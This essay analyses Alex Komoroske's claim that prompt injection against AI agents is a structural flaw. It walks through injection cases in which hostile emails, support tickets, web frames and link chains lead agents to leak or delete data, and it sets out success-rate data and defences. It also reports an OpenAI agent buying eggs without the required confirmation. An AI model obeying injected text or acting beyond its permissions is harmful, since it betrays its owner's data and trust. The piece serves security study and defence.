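# Alex Komoroske on Prompt Injection and the Security of AI Agents

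## How prompt injection works, and why Komoroske calls it structural

Alex Komoroske, a former Google and Stripe executive who now runs the start-up Common Tools, argues that AI agents have a security flaw in how people build them. An agent reads text from strangers, and if that text contains instructions, the agent may carry them out using its owner's data and permissions. This attack is called prompt injection, and Komoroske thinks only a different architecture underneath the model will stop it.

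Komoroske spent 13 years at Google, according to Every's *He's Building AI for the Person You Want to Become*, and then ran corporate strategy at Stripe, the payments company. His work at Google included product management for Chrome's web platform, according to The Slow Hunch's *Alex Komoroske (Common Tools)* (2025). That experience is relevant because people who build browsers assume that any web page may be hostile, which most other engineers never have to do. He is chief executive and a cofounder of Common Tools, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter) that is building a private "fabric" for a person's data and for small pieces of AI-made software. This is the kind of alternative he recommends, so he has a commercial stake in the conclusion that the present design is beyond repair. That stake is more of a reason to question his remedy than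 his diagnosis, which people with no such product to sell have also reached.

Komoroske's fullest spoken account is a July 2025 interview on the podcast *AI & I*, available in Every's *Transcript*. A few days later he published an essay on the web's security model, *Why Aggregators Ate the Internet* (Komoroske, 2025). The rest of the material here comes from "Bits and Bobs", a public document where he adds raw notes every week. The notes are blunt and often only a line long, so the argument below has to be pieced together.

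### Agents, tools and the attack

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It cannot open an inbox by itself. To make an agent, programmers wrap the model in an ordinary program and give it a list of tools, such as "search the mail" or "fetch this page". When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The software developer Simon Willison, in *111 posts tagged “ai-agents”*, defines agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

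The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for those connections. A company that runs a calendar or a ticket system can publish one MCP server that any compatible assistant can use. Much of the protocol's appeal, and much of the trouble with it, comes from letting users freely combine servers from different sources.

Prompt injection happens when a model treats text it was only supposed to process as an instruction and follows it. For example, a recruiter's software might ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has written, in invisible type, an instruction to approve the application. Willison coined the term in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something its maker forbids. Prompt injection usually harms the user, while jailbreaking embarrasses the model's vendor, so developers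 who confuse the two tend to conclude that the problem is the vendor's to solve.

### Why escaping works for code and fails for prose

Older software had a version of this problem, and Komoroske's argument depends on how programmers solved it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website puts whatever a visitor types in a name field directly into an SQL command. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types a quotation mark to end the name early, then adds some SQL, which the database runs as part of the command. Cross-site scripting is the same mistake on a web page. A site displays a visitor's comment that contains JavaScript, and the next reader's browser runs it.

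Both attacks can be prevented. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as SQL. Web frameworks convert the characters that would begin a piece of code into equivalents that the browser displays as text.

In a February 2025 note, *LLMs don't distinguish between passive context and active instructions* (Bits and Bobs), Komoroske explained why such cures work. Code is inert until a parser accepts it and something executes it. The grammar is strict, so a defender knows in advance what could run. Without having to work out what the sender intended, the defender can confine suspicious input to a region that the grammar treats as inert, such as a quoted string, or mangle it until it no longer parses.

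English has no special character to escape. "Forward the March invoices" is the same four words whether the user types them as a request or a stranger writes them in a message that the user wants summarised. A language model can still follow the sentence when it is in quotation marks, and scrambling it enough to make it safe would also destroy the content the user wanted read.

Komoroske (2025) also argues in *Bits and Bobs 9/2/25* that software can parse HTML and JavaScript exactly, but only a language model can parse natural language in general, and the text it parses can trick it. A second model that screens messages for the first can therefore be tricked in the same way. This is what he means when he tells his interviewer that language models make all text "effectively executable", and why he calls SQL injection "child's play" by comparison.

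Komoroske makes SQL injection sound a little easier to solve than it was. It did enormous damage for years because developers forgot the fix or had never heard of it. But Willison (2025) notes that parameterised queries, used correctly, protect a system completely, and that a developer who makes a mistake can fix it and restore that protection. No one can yet offer the same protection for a model that reads email.

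Komoroske's diagnosis has official support. The technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C warned in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. In David C's account, a language model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges can induce to use them on their behalf. Engineers can fix the ordinary kind, but David C doubts that they can fix this one. David C is more cautious than Komoroske, writing that prompt injection may never have a complete solution, where Komoroske writes that it "has no solution".

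Chat systems mark which passages come from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to rank them accordingly. This helps, but the marks are more tokens in the same stream, and they affect the model's output only because of that training. No other software enforces the ranking. The security writers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan make the point in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces: "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges."

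So "structural" is a claim about guarantees, and it can be true even if nearly all injections fail. Komoroske expects smarter models to bring diminishing returns here, but there is some evidence against that forecast. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, reports a July 2026 test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of the company's models. The structural claim implies that a system's security cannot depend on how its model interprets text, though it does not imply that every system containing a model is insecure.

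### A stranger's email

In the interview, Komoroske gives the example of an assistant that has access to its owner's inbox and financial records and can send data out. A stranger's email gets past the spam filter. The email includes a request for whoever reads it to send the financial records to an outside address. The owner, who has not opened the email, asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail.

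The program fetches the messages and places them in the model's input, next to the owner's request. The input now contains two requests, and nothing outside the model ranks one above the other. If the model acts on the stranger's request, it calls the tool that reads the records, then the tool that sends. The program runs both because the owner authorised them. The stranger needs no password or malicious software, and each component acts within its permissions.

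The attack would not work every time. Willison, writing in mid-2025, thought there was "a very good chance" that a model would comply with such a request, and stressed that the same model may behave differently on different runs. But an attacker can reword the message and send it to a great many people.

Komoroske insists that trusting the tools does not help against prompt injection. When Anthropic first let users connect its Claude assistant to outside services, it offered about a dozen approved integrations, which he likens to an app store. Such approval can establish that a mail connector is honest, but an honest connector still delivers hostile mail. The permission dialogues that appear when a user links an account have the same gap, because they let the user control whether the assistant may read the inbox but not whose words in it may steer the assistant.

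His second example comes from the workplace. Companies use Jira to track bugs and tasks, and many automatically file tickets in it from what customers submit. If such a company connects an agent to Jira, any customer can write to the agent. A month after the interview, the security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated much the same thing. According to Willison (2025), the attack involved Zendesk, which handles customers' support emails and often feeds them into Jira, and it targeted the coding tool Cursor, connected to Jira through MCP. Dishonest tools are a real but different danger, and vetting is at least relevant to them. Willison (2025) describes MCP tools that change their own definitions after the user has approved them.

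Some engineers reply that people are misusing MCP. Komoroske recalls that when someone published fifteen simple injection attacks on it, the top comment on the forum Hacker News was that MCP is only for local, trusted material. He compares this to telling people not to clean their ears with cotton swabs. People connect assistants to their email anyway, because that is where the useful information is.

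### Network requests as actions

Komoroske (2025), in *Bits and Bobs 4/28/25*, classes fetching a web page as an action, although it feels like reading and permission systems tend to treat it that way. The sender of a request cannot see what the receiving machine does with it, so a careful designer has to assume that the machine could do anything. The request also sends information out. If an agent loads a picture of a cat from an address that ends in the owner's account number, whoever runs that server now has the account number in a log file. The owner can change a password afterwards but cannot retrieve the data, which is why Komoroske counts every network request as potentially irreversible.

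This sounds excessive until one looks at how little an attacker needs. Anthropic designed Claude's page-fetching tool so that the model could not compose addresses of its own; it could visit only those that the user had typed, that a search had returned or, as it turned out, that appeared on a page it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got round this. Paul built a site whose pages linked to further pages letter by letter, and gave the model a pretext for spelling out its user's name by choosing links. Every address was one that the rules allowed. The sequence of choices still gave away the user's name, home city and employer. (Anthropic has since closed the hole.)

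In July 2025, Komoroske thought large attacks had not yet happened because the people wiring up such agents were still mostly tinkerers. Attempts have increased since. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google's security researchers scanned successive versions of a web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The scan counted injections on web pages and did not measure how many agents followed them.

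### The lethal trifecta, and what it leaves out

Three weeks before the interview, Willison wrote what became the best-known description of the danger. He said an agent is open to data theft if it combines the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. One of his examples was a GitHub connector that provided all three by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where an outsider could see them.

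Komoroske and Willison agree on the mechanism, and Komoroske credits Willison's writing in both the interview and the notes, but they count the ingredients differently. In the interview, Komoroske names two: untrusted text in the prompt and tools with irreversible side effects. Those side effects include sending private data to a stranger, but also deleting a folder or paying a bill, neither of which has to leak data.

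The trifecta does not cover such cases, as Willison (2025) conceded that November in *New prompt injection papers*. He welcomed Meta's proposed "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can "change state or communicate externally". Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe. Willison later objected on Hacker News, writing as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, that this pair can do harm even without access to private data. Komoroske had named nearly the same pair in July. The pair does not cover the doctored CV, which can do harm without any tools if a recruiter believes the score.

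Willison advises users to keep the three ingredients apart, but Komoroske wants people to be able to combine them, because an assistant that lacks one is much less useful. His larger addition is to blame the difficulty of doing so on a security model that software inherited from the web. He holds that this model can safely allow any two of untrusted code, sensitive data and network access, but not all three. He calls this limit the iron triangle. If all text is executable, a stranger's email counts as untrusted code, and the trifecta looks like the same triangle in a new setting.

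### The expensive eggs

Komoroske is clear that one story from the interview is not an example of prompt injection. Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had logged the agent in to grocery services that held his credit card details. It found eggs at $5.99 on one site, then moved to Instacart, and a few minutes later Fowler got a phone notification that it had bought eggs at $13.19, which came to about $31 with the tip and fees. OpenAI's rules required the agent to ask before buying anything, and the company said it had made a mistake.

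Nobody attacked Fowler, and the AI Incident Database lists the case as unintentional, so it is not evidence that prompt injection is structural. It does support the other half of Komoroske's worry, that an agent with a stored credit card can do something its owner cannot easily undo. Lowering an agent's error rate also does less to prevent attacks than accidents. An agent that misreads one shopping request in a thousand will, other things being equal, cost its owner money about one time in a thousand, but an attacker who finds the one message in a thousand that works will send it every time.

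## Whether better models, sandboxes or fewer permissions can solve it

An attacker who finds one message that works can send it to everyone, which is a problem for the most popular remedy, waiting for models that are harder to trick. Developers also propose running agents in sandboxes and giving them fewer permissions. Komoroske objects to all three remedies, but some of his objections are stronger than others.

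### Better models

Komoroske calls it absurd to claim that prompt injection will stop being a problem once language models get perfectly good at not being tricked, because no finite amount of work can make them perfect. His term for an assumption of perfection hidden in an otherwise practical-sounding argument is "smuggled infinity", a phrase he took from his friend Ben Mathis. In the interview with Every, he applied the same reasoning to ordinary mistakes, saying that an agent could decide correctly 99.999% of the time and still be unusable if the exception might be a $5,000 purchase.

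Prompt injection is harder to train against because attackers adapt. When developers train a model to resist one wording, attackers look for another, which makes them what Komoroske calls a "coevolving adversary". Speech transcription software, by contrast, has a fairly fixed target, since accents do not change to defeat it. Komoroske concludes that developers get only "logarithmic benefit for exponential cost". If benefit is logarithmic, going from 100 units of work to 1,000 brings the same improvement as going from 10 to 100. In the interview he described a value curve that flattens and a cost curve that steepens, and said that the work is no longer worth doing past the point where they cross.

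He offers no measurements for either curve, and an opponent who adapts does not by itself imply those shapes. One reply to the smuggled infinity is that critics who demand perfection of agents may be smuggling in an infinity from the other side. Banks accept some card fraud, and companies let employees read email although a few will fall for phishing. Komoroske partly grants this in *Bits and Bobs 2/2/26* (2026), where he remarks that security "is about economics more than technology". On that view, a defence only has to make attacks unprofitable, and how often they succeed matters a good deal.

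### The Claude for Chrome figure

In August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its Claude model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Komoroske's notes mistakenly give the second figure as 11.1%. In one case, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and the unprotected agent deleted them without checking. The new safeguards stopped that attack.

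Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate", and Komoroske thought it several orders of magnitude too high for the mass market. Both were judging the extension in its most exposed state, an autonomous mode in which Claude acts without most of the usual requests for confirmation. Anthropic ran all the tests in this mode but did not recommend it to users. It also limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers and blocked Claude from financial sites.

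An attacker can raise the odds of success by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 11%, ten attempts give about a 69% chance. With p at 0.1%, a thousand attempts give about 63%. The second case is realistic because Anthropic reports a rate below 0.08% in internal testing for a later version of the extension, running its Opus 4.8 model, and sending a thousand emails costs a spammer almost nothing.

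This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because attempts are rarely independent and the average success rate over a test is not the probability that a given attempt succeeds. If 11% of the attacks in a test always work and the rest never do, the average is 11%, but repeating an attack that fails achieves nothing, and an attacker with one that works needs a single attempt. Real results fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* lists success rates against Opus 4.5, a Claude model from November 2025, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

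Independence matters less when a message is sent to many people. If the success rate across inboxes is 0.1%, a million emails produce a thousand successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Because many people use the same few models, those successes may be clustered, with one message failing everywhere and the next working on a large share of its targets.

### How far the rates have fallen

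Anthropic's next models did much better. When Anthropic opened the extension to all paying customers in 2026, it reported in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that no attack from its original evaluation had succeeded against three newer models, even without the extra safeguards. It replaced that test with a harder one that used attacks from professional red-teamers (people hired to break a system). Without extra safeguards, those attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against Opus 5. With the current safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic rated low in severity.

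Progress has also been quick. In browser tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% with Opus 4.8 to 3.7% with Opus 5. Anthropic does not give the cost of these gains, so they cannot refute a claim about cost, but they are hard to reconcile with Komoroske's view that smarter models were already bringing very little improvement.

He was right about the adversary, however. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a failure rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker allowed 100 attempts in each environment. On the newer test, the same model with the best safeguards from that November has a failure rate of 16.7%. Anthropic changed its grading and some settings in between, but better attacks probably explain most of the difference. Opus 5's failure rate also rose on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Decoder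 gave it as 2.0% after 15 attempts in July 2026, and by September it was 4.8%, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

The September figure comes from Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan built this benchmark from 1,804 attacks that people had submitted to public contests, choosing those that worked on several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Komoroske guessed in September 2025 that Anthropic's competitors were doing much worse than its 11%, and on this evidence they were still doing much worse than Anthropic a year later. However, most of the detailed public data comes from Anthropic. VentureBeat observed in spring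 2026 that Anthropic broke its results down by kind of task and other developers did not.

A fixed set of attacks is easier to defend against than a person who can see what failed and try again. Anthropic acknowledges this, so it also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks as it goes. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The "probes" in the results below are an extra safeguard that checks incoming text for injections before the model acts on it. All three models had extended reasoning turned on.

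| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

With probes, a persistent attacker still broke Fable 5.1 in nearly half the scenarios, although only one attempt in fifty worked. Independent attempts at that rate would have breached about 39 of the 40 scenarios, so the weakness is concentrated in certain ones. Sonnet 5, the least capable of the three models, was the hardest to fool, which suggests that resistance does not come from general intelligence. Anthropic points out that the test favors the attacker. Real attackers usually cannot rehearse on the system they mean to attack, and they risk being caught with every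 failed attempt.

So the fall in rates counts against Komoroske's forecast of diminishing returns, but not against the structural claim. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Komoroske called 11% orders of magnitude too high but didn't say what rate would be low enough. Some of the newest results, on different tests, are about two orders of magnitude lower than 11%.

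### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a model can reach, but the model is still as easy to trick. The sandbox is usually a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer running inside a real one, so that a program in the VM cannot touch files outside it. Many people proposed sandboxing OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent first released in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It became popular in early 2026, when it was renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw. Enthusiasts ran it themselves and connected it to, in Komoroske's words, "every MCP and every file on your computer". He thought it was the most interesting thing in AI since ChatGPT, and also catastrophically insecure.

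Some of its users said they were safe because they ran it in a VM. Komoroske found this hilarious, since they had then put all their sensitive data into the VM. He compares it to locking the back door of a house that has no front wall. In the example of the stranger's email, the inbox, the financial records and a working internet connection are all inside the VM. The agent reads the email, opens the records and sends them off, using only the connection its owner gave it. The VM protects the rest of the laptop, but not the data the attacker wanted.

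The next proposal is usually to keep the data outside the sandbox and give the agent controlled access to it. Komoroske calls this a cul-de-sac. He cites security engineer Ben Laurie's argument about POSIX, the standard interface through which programs on Unix-like systems open files and start other programs. Laurie argues that giving a contained program the whole interface makes the container ineffective, because it leaves no clear boundary to enforce.

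Komoroske calls sandboxes "necessary but nowhere near sufficient", and he expects the next big thing in software to use the web browser's sandbox, the most hardened one that is also useful. A VM is good protection for an agent that reads public pages and has no logins. It could even prevent theft from an agent holding private data, if the owner cut off the network. But without a network the agent couldn't answer email, which is what the person who installed OpenClaw wanted it to do.

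Komoroske thinks coding agents took off first partly because they are easier to secure. Programmers keep their files in git, a system that records every version, so they can undo most damage. They are careful about whose code they let into a project, which leaves fewer openings for injected text. They already use VMs, and most of the work happens on their own machines.

Early tests supported his view. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical desktop, the chance of a breach reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The later Shade results make coding look much less safe. Git can restore deleted files but cannot undo the leak of a password, and programmers routinely install packages written by strangers. In August 2025 attackers altered Nx, a popular package, so that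 installing it prompted the user's own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search the machine for secrets. This was not quite prompt injection, because the attackers could already run code on the machine, but it got past the care that Komoroske was counting on.

### Fewer permissions

The simplest version of the fewer-permissions approach is Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three things: untrusted input, private data, and the power to act or communicate. An unsupervised assistant that handles email has all three, so its owner would have to remove one to follow the rule.

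If an agent reads messages only from approved senders, strangers cannot reach it, but neither can new clients, and somebody may still hijack an approved sender's account. If it has no private data, it can research a holiday on the open web but cannot check when its owner is free. If it cannot act or communicate, it can summarise the inbox but not reply, book anything or load a live web page. Each restriction works however easily the model is fooled, as long as software outside the model enforces it. Neither better models nor sandboxes protect an agent full of private data as reliably.

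OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits how data can leave ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the optional setting, which is off by default, in February 2026 for people at unusual risk, such as executives. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also disables features such as agent mode and deep research. This treats fetching a page as an action, as Komoroske recommends. An injected instruction can still reach the model and corrupt an answer, but it has far fewer ways to send data out. Users who turn the setting on lose access to up-to-date information and most of ChatGPT's ability to act as an agent.

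The Rule of Two also lets an agent have all three properties if a person supervises it. This works for a few important decisions, but a user who has to approve every click will soon approve without reading, or stop using the agent. Claude's extension used to ask for approval of each action. It can now approve actions by itself after a classifier (a second model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks them against the user's original request. Komoroske's objection that a second model can also be tricked applies here. Anthropic answers that an attack would have to get past both the probes on incoming text and the classifier on outgoing actions. That makes a successful attack less likely, but it doesn't rule out an action the way removing the permission for it would.

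Komoroske's main objection to restrictions is that people will not keep to them. He describes companies as keeping the insulation on the wires while users chew through it to get at the power, and he cites OpenClaw as evidence. He also repeats Fabian Stelzer's trilemma that, until someone solves prompt injection, a personal assistant can be any two of useful, autonomous and safe. This argument is about what users want, and it does not show that restrictions fail for the people who accept them. A restricted agent is enough for many jobs.

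### Whether agents can safely reach the mass market

In September 2025 Komoroske wrote that without a structural answer to prompt injection, agents "can't safely reach mass market". He thought Anthropic's published failure rate might put "a low ceiling on the whole category" of AI browsers, and offered what he called a random theory that Anthropic wanted that result.

Fear of prompt injection has not kept agents out of use. Anthropic expanded its Chrome extension from 1,000 testers to every paid plan, and let it act with less supervision along the way. OpenClaw spread even though, as Komoroske said, no company would have dared to build it. In February 2026 he linked to an article about a new AI feature built into Chrome that could shop and log in for users. But paying subscribers and hobbyists are not yet the general public, and that same month he was still asking who would take Claude Code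 from "100k geeks to 1B people".

His actual sentence included the word "safely", and there is less evidence on that part. People do attempt these attacks. Google's researchers found more malicious injections on the web in early 2026 than a few months before, and Anthropic collects attacks for training partly by monitoring real use. The Zendesk attack and the one that spelled out a user's name through links were demonstrations by researchers, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. Victims are hard to count because when an agent leaks data using permissions its owner granted, the owner may see no sign of it.

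If "safe" means guaranteed, Komoroske is right about any agent that reads strangers' text, holds private data and can send it out unsupervised, because no safeguard on such an agent comes with a guarantee. But "safe" could also mean that losses stay at a level people will tolerate, as they do with card fraud. Judging that would require figures on actual losses, not just attack rates from a laboratory. In July 2025, he said there had been no large attacks because only tinkerers had connected their data to agents. That explanation gets weaker as ordinary customers do the same, and if large thefts stay rare, their rarity will become evidence against his view.

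## The web's same-origin model and what Komoroske thinks is wrong with it

Web browsers have run strangers' code since the 1990s. Most pages contain some, and the browser runs it without asking whether the user trusts whoever wrote it. This is reasonably safe because of the same-origin policy, which stops one site's code from reading another site's data. In his interview with Every, Komoroske calls this "a very reasonable and good security model", since it lets people click a link without first investigating the site. He objects to what happens once they give the site some data.

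### What the policy blocks and allows

An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (http or https), host (such as www.example.com) and port (a number that identifies one service on a machine). Two pages share an origin only if all three match.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the example of a user who has bank.com open in one tab and attacker.com in another. The browser runs attacker.com's code but won't let it read or change the bank's page. The code also can't read the bank's cookies, the small pieces of data a site uses to recognise a returning visitor. Even if attacker.com displays the bank's page in a frame inside its own, its code can't read the frame's contents.

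In *The Web Origin Concept*, the internet standard on the subject, Barth (2011) explains that a page can generally send information to another origin but not read from it. The page can also show another origin's images and run its scripts, and bank.com can let particular origins read some of its data. Links would not work without permission to send, but that permission also lets a page that has obtained a user's data pass it on to anyone.

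### One night at Netscape

Komoroske has told the history of the policy in two ways. In his July 2025 essay, he calls it "a quick fix the Netscape browser team implemented one night in the 1990s". In his notes from that April, he says it "emerged organically", and he says much the same in the interview. In this second version, the earliest web pages stored nothing and ran no code, so they needed no security model. Then browsers added cookies and had to decide which sites should receive which cookies. JavaScript and local storage followed, and reusing the existing boundary for each new feature was easier than inventing another.

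The record fits the second version better. Someone may have written the first check in a night, but the policy took longer. Netscape's own guide, *JavaScript Security in Communicator 4.x*, dates the policy from Navigator 2.0, with "necessary coverage fixes" in the next two releases. MacManus's *1996* puts the release of Navigator 2.0 in March 1996. In *The Birth of “Disable JavaScript”*, Nielsen quotes a programming manual that describes Netscape plugging holes one at a time, including one that let a script list the folders on a user's computer. After more bad press, Netscape introduced a general rule that a script could not read a window whose contents came from a different server. Brendan Eich, JavaScript's inventor, says in *The Same-Origin Saga* that the policy split from a single precise rule into several variations as the web evolved.

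Netscape also tried something closer to what Komoroske now wants. Navigator 3.0 included an experimental feature called data tainting, which marked private data, and anything a script derived from it, with the server it belonged to. If a script tried to send marked data elsewhere, the browser asked the user first. Netscape disabled tainting in the next version in favour of digitally signed scripts, which it considered more secure. Barth says that taint tracking and similar models "proved difficult to implement at the time". So Komoroske exaggerates when he says of people who build software that "we don't know another way to think", because Netscape's engineers knew of another way but couldn't make it practical.

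Komoroske's term "same-origin paradigm" also covers phone apps, each of which keeps its data separate from the others'. Techdirt's *How One 1990s Browser Decision Created Big Tech’s Data Monopolies* endorsed the essay, but one reader objected that Android isolates apps by giving each its own user account, a feature of the much older Unix system. If the reader is right, phones did not inherit this isolation from Netscape, but Komoroske's security argument depends only on their resemblance to the web.

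### The iron triangle

In Komoroske's iron triangle of untrusted code, sensitive data and network access, untrusted code is any code about which no one has made a trust decision, so it may be harmless. But if it is malicious and can both read the user's financial login and open a connection, it can send the login to its author. The operating system can check whether the program may read the file and whether it may use the network, but it doesn't follow the data through the program. It therefore can't identify which requests contain the login, and has to block the program, its access to the data or its access to the network.

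Web pages can run anyone's code and use the network, but they start out without any sensitive data about the visitor. App stores restrict untrusted code instead. An app can have both the user's data and a network connection, but only after a company such as Apple has reviewed it. Komoroske points out that Apple takes 30%.

Older desktop software keeps all three. A traditional Windows program could read the user's files and send them anywhere, so users had to be careful about what they installed. His interviewer, Dan Shipper, observed that Windows still had a vibrant software ecosystem, and Komoroske agreed that people can do without the triangle. The triangle limits what a system can do safely, but people often accept less safety.

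### All-or-nothing permission

When someone tries a new app for organising photos, the phone shows a prompt for permission to let the app see them. The prompt doesn't cover what the app may do with the photos afterwards, because the phone can't enforce limits on that. Komoroske says the user is trusting "whoever controls this origin, now and forever", which would include a company that buys the app next year.

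Phones now let people share a few chosen photos instead of the whole library, which limits what the app gets but not where the app sends it. Contracts and privacy law do restrict what companies may do with data, so permission is all or nothing only in what the software enforces. The web has a technical reason for treating a site as a unit. Barth explains that browsers do not isolate pages within an origin, so a page denied a privilege can usually get it through another page in the same origin. Barth therefore advises designers to grant privileges to whole origins.

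Komoroske also blames this model for the concentration of data in a few large companies. Moving data to a new service is tedious and somewhat scary, so people prefer the service that already has it. They choose a scheduling feature in Google Calendar over a start-up's clever tool that does something similar, and Google then has more data and can offer still more. He concludes that under this model "more privacy means more centralization", because isolation keeps data from small, unknown developers while the largest companies keep collecting it. The mechanism is plausible, but network effects and economies of scale also concentrate data. Komoroske himself names two other centralising forces: the cost of creating software, and products that improve as more people use them, such as social networks and search engines. Removing the barriers between programs might also do less than he hopes. The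 Techdirt reader who raised the point about Android added that Windows programs could open each other's files and still often failed to work together.

### From apps to agents

Komoroske explains the triangle and prompt injection separately, so the link between them here is partly a reconstruction. An app store vets code so that an app can safely combine private data with a network connection. But if text can act as code, a legitimate email assistant runs a small unvetted program with the assistant's permissions each time it reads a stranger's message. The store was right to trust the app, but vetting it no longer keeps untrusted code away from the data.

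Cross-site scripting bypasses the same-origin policy in a similar way, because an attacker's script on a trusted page can read whatever the site can. The analogy is limited because a hostile script runs every time, while a hostile email works only if the model follows its instructions.

Browser agents are a good test of this reasoning because they run inside the browser, which enforces the same-origin policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven of them in January and February 2026. They built web pages on two domains about a fictional Alice, with a different animal on each page or frame, and asked the agents which animals Alice liked. If an agent mentioned horses, for instance, it must have read the embedded frame. Because agents behave inconsistently, the researchers repeated each failed request at least three times in fresh chats, and counted an ability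 as present if they saw it once.

| Browser agent | Reads frames from another origin | Reads tabs from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, after a January 2026 update |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
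| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | Through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The four agents that read frames from other origins can also type into pages, so they can send out what they read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used this to steal data through Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page embedded a frame from another origin and told the agent to include the frame's content in any summary, then type the summary into a form that submitted itself. When the user asked for a summary, the framed content went to the attacker. They also used a frame to steal content from the page around it. This is more worrying because many ordinary pages contain frames with advertisements, while banks usually stop other sites from framing their pages.

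For Gemini, Claude and Comet, the researchers found the conditions for the same attack but no injection that worked. The three models refused a simple instruction on a page, even though the user had told them to do whatever the page said. OpenAI declined the report on Atlas because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The study therefore doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. It does show that the same-origin policy in these four products is only as strong as the model's resistance to being tricked. The browser used to enforce the policy every time, but enforcement now depends on the kind of success rate that Anthropic publishes.

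One weakness the study found requires no injected instruction. Several agents remember pages from earlier chats, so a false statement on one site can resurface in an answer about another. A phishing page could list a wrong phone number for the user's bank, and the agent might give the user that number weeks later. In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise people to avoid agentic browsers for now, but in their online FAQ, updated in April 2026, they ask users only to "proceed with caution".

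### Extending the policy to agents

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2026, also describes successful attacks on several unnamed agentic browsers. In one, a page contained instructions for the agent to open a site where the user was logged in, find the user's name and visit an address with that name in front of "wikipedia.org". Looking up that address reveals the name to anyone who can see the lookup unencrypted, even though no such page exists. Trail of Bits blames inadequate isolation and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

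Under their rule, the browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. Once the list contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If it contains more than one, the agent may send none, because no one can tell which origin influenced the model. Each attached file counts as a separate origin. The agent may search the web only while the list is empty.

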